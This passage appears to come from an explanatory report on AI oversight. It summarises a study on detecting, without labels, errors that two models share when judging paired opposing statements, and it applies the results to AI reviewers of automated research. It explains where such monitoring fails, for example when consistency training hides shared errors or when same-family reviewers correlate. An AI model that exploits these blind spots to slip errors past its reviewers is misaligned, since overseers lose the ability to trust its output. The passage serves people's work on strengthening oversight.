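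Label-free checks can catch some of these shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked pairs of models about opposing statements, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one of the two statements is true, so if both models accept both, they must share an error. The developer can detect this without knowing which statement is false. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, because their answers look the same as agreement on the truth.

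Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of statements. Both accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those ten they both also accept the true one. Without labels, the developer can be certain of at least six shared errors but cannot detect the other four. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other statistic from the unlabeled verdicts can raise this minimum without some assumption about which statements are true.

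They tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. On three of the datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false. The label-free check could guarantee only that at least 2% to 11% was false. They also note that a system trained to answer such pairs consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the guaranteed minimum approaches zero however many errors it shares. The refinement step in the agents' CCS method trains for a similar kind of consistency. A developer who used that method to train both an automated researcher and its reviewer could lose much of this warning about shared errors.

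Choosing a reviewer from a different family of models, such as Llama instead of Qwen, helped less than one might expect. The share of false statements that two models both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false statements and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20% and the correlation is 0.36, the share is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%.

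In the experiments, using different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but shared acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type of probe, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate reviewer may therefore help more than a more unusual one, although more accurate models also tend to share more errors.

The models in this study judged short statements without reasoning first, and research reports rarely divide into pairs of statements where exactly one is true. Gorbett and colleagues also tried to rank the statements that both models accept by how likely they were to be shared errors. A detector trained on labeled examples had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar data, and a score based only on the probes' confidence reached 0.77. On datasets the detectors hadn't seen, AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. People reviewing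 automated research could use such a ranking to decide what to read first, but many shared errors would still be far down the list.
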